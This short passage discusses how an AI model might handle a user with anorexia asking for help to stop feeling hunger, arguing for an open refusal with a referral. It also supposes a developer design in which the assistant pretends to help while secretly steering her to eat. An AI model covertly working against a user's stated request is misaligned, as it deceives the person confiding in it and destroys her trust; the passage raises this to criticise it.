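If a woman with anorexia asks an assistant to help her stop feeling hungry, it should refuse, because success could kill her. It should tell her that it is refusing and encourage her to contact a doctor or someone she trusts. A developer who had the assistant pretend to help while gradually persuading her to eat could do her good, but she would be confiding in an assistant that was secretly working against her request. If she found out, she might stop telling anyone that she was hungry.
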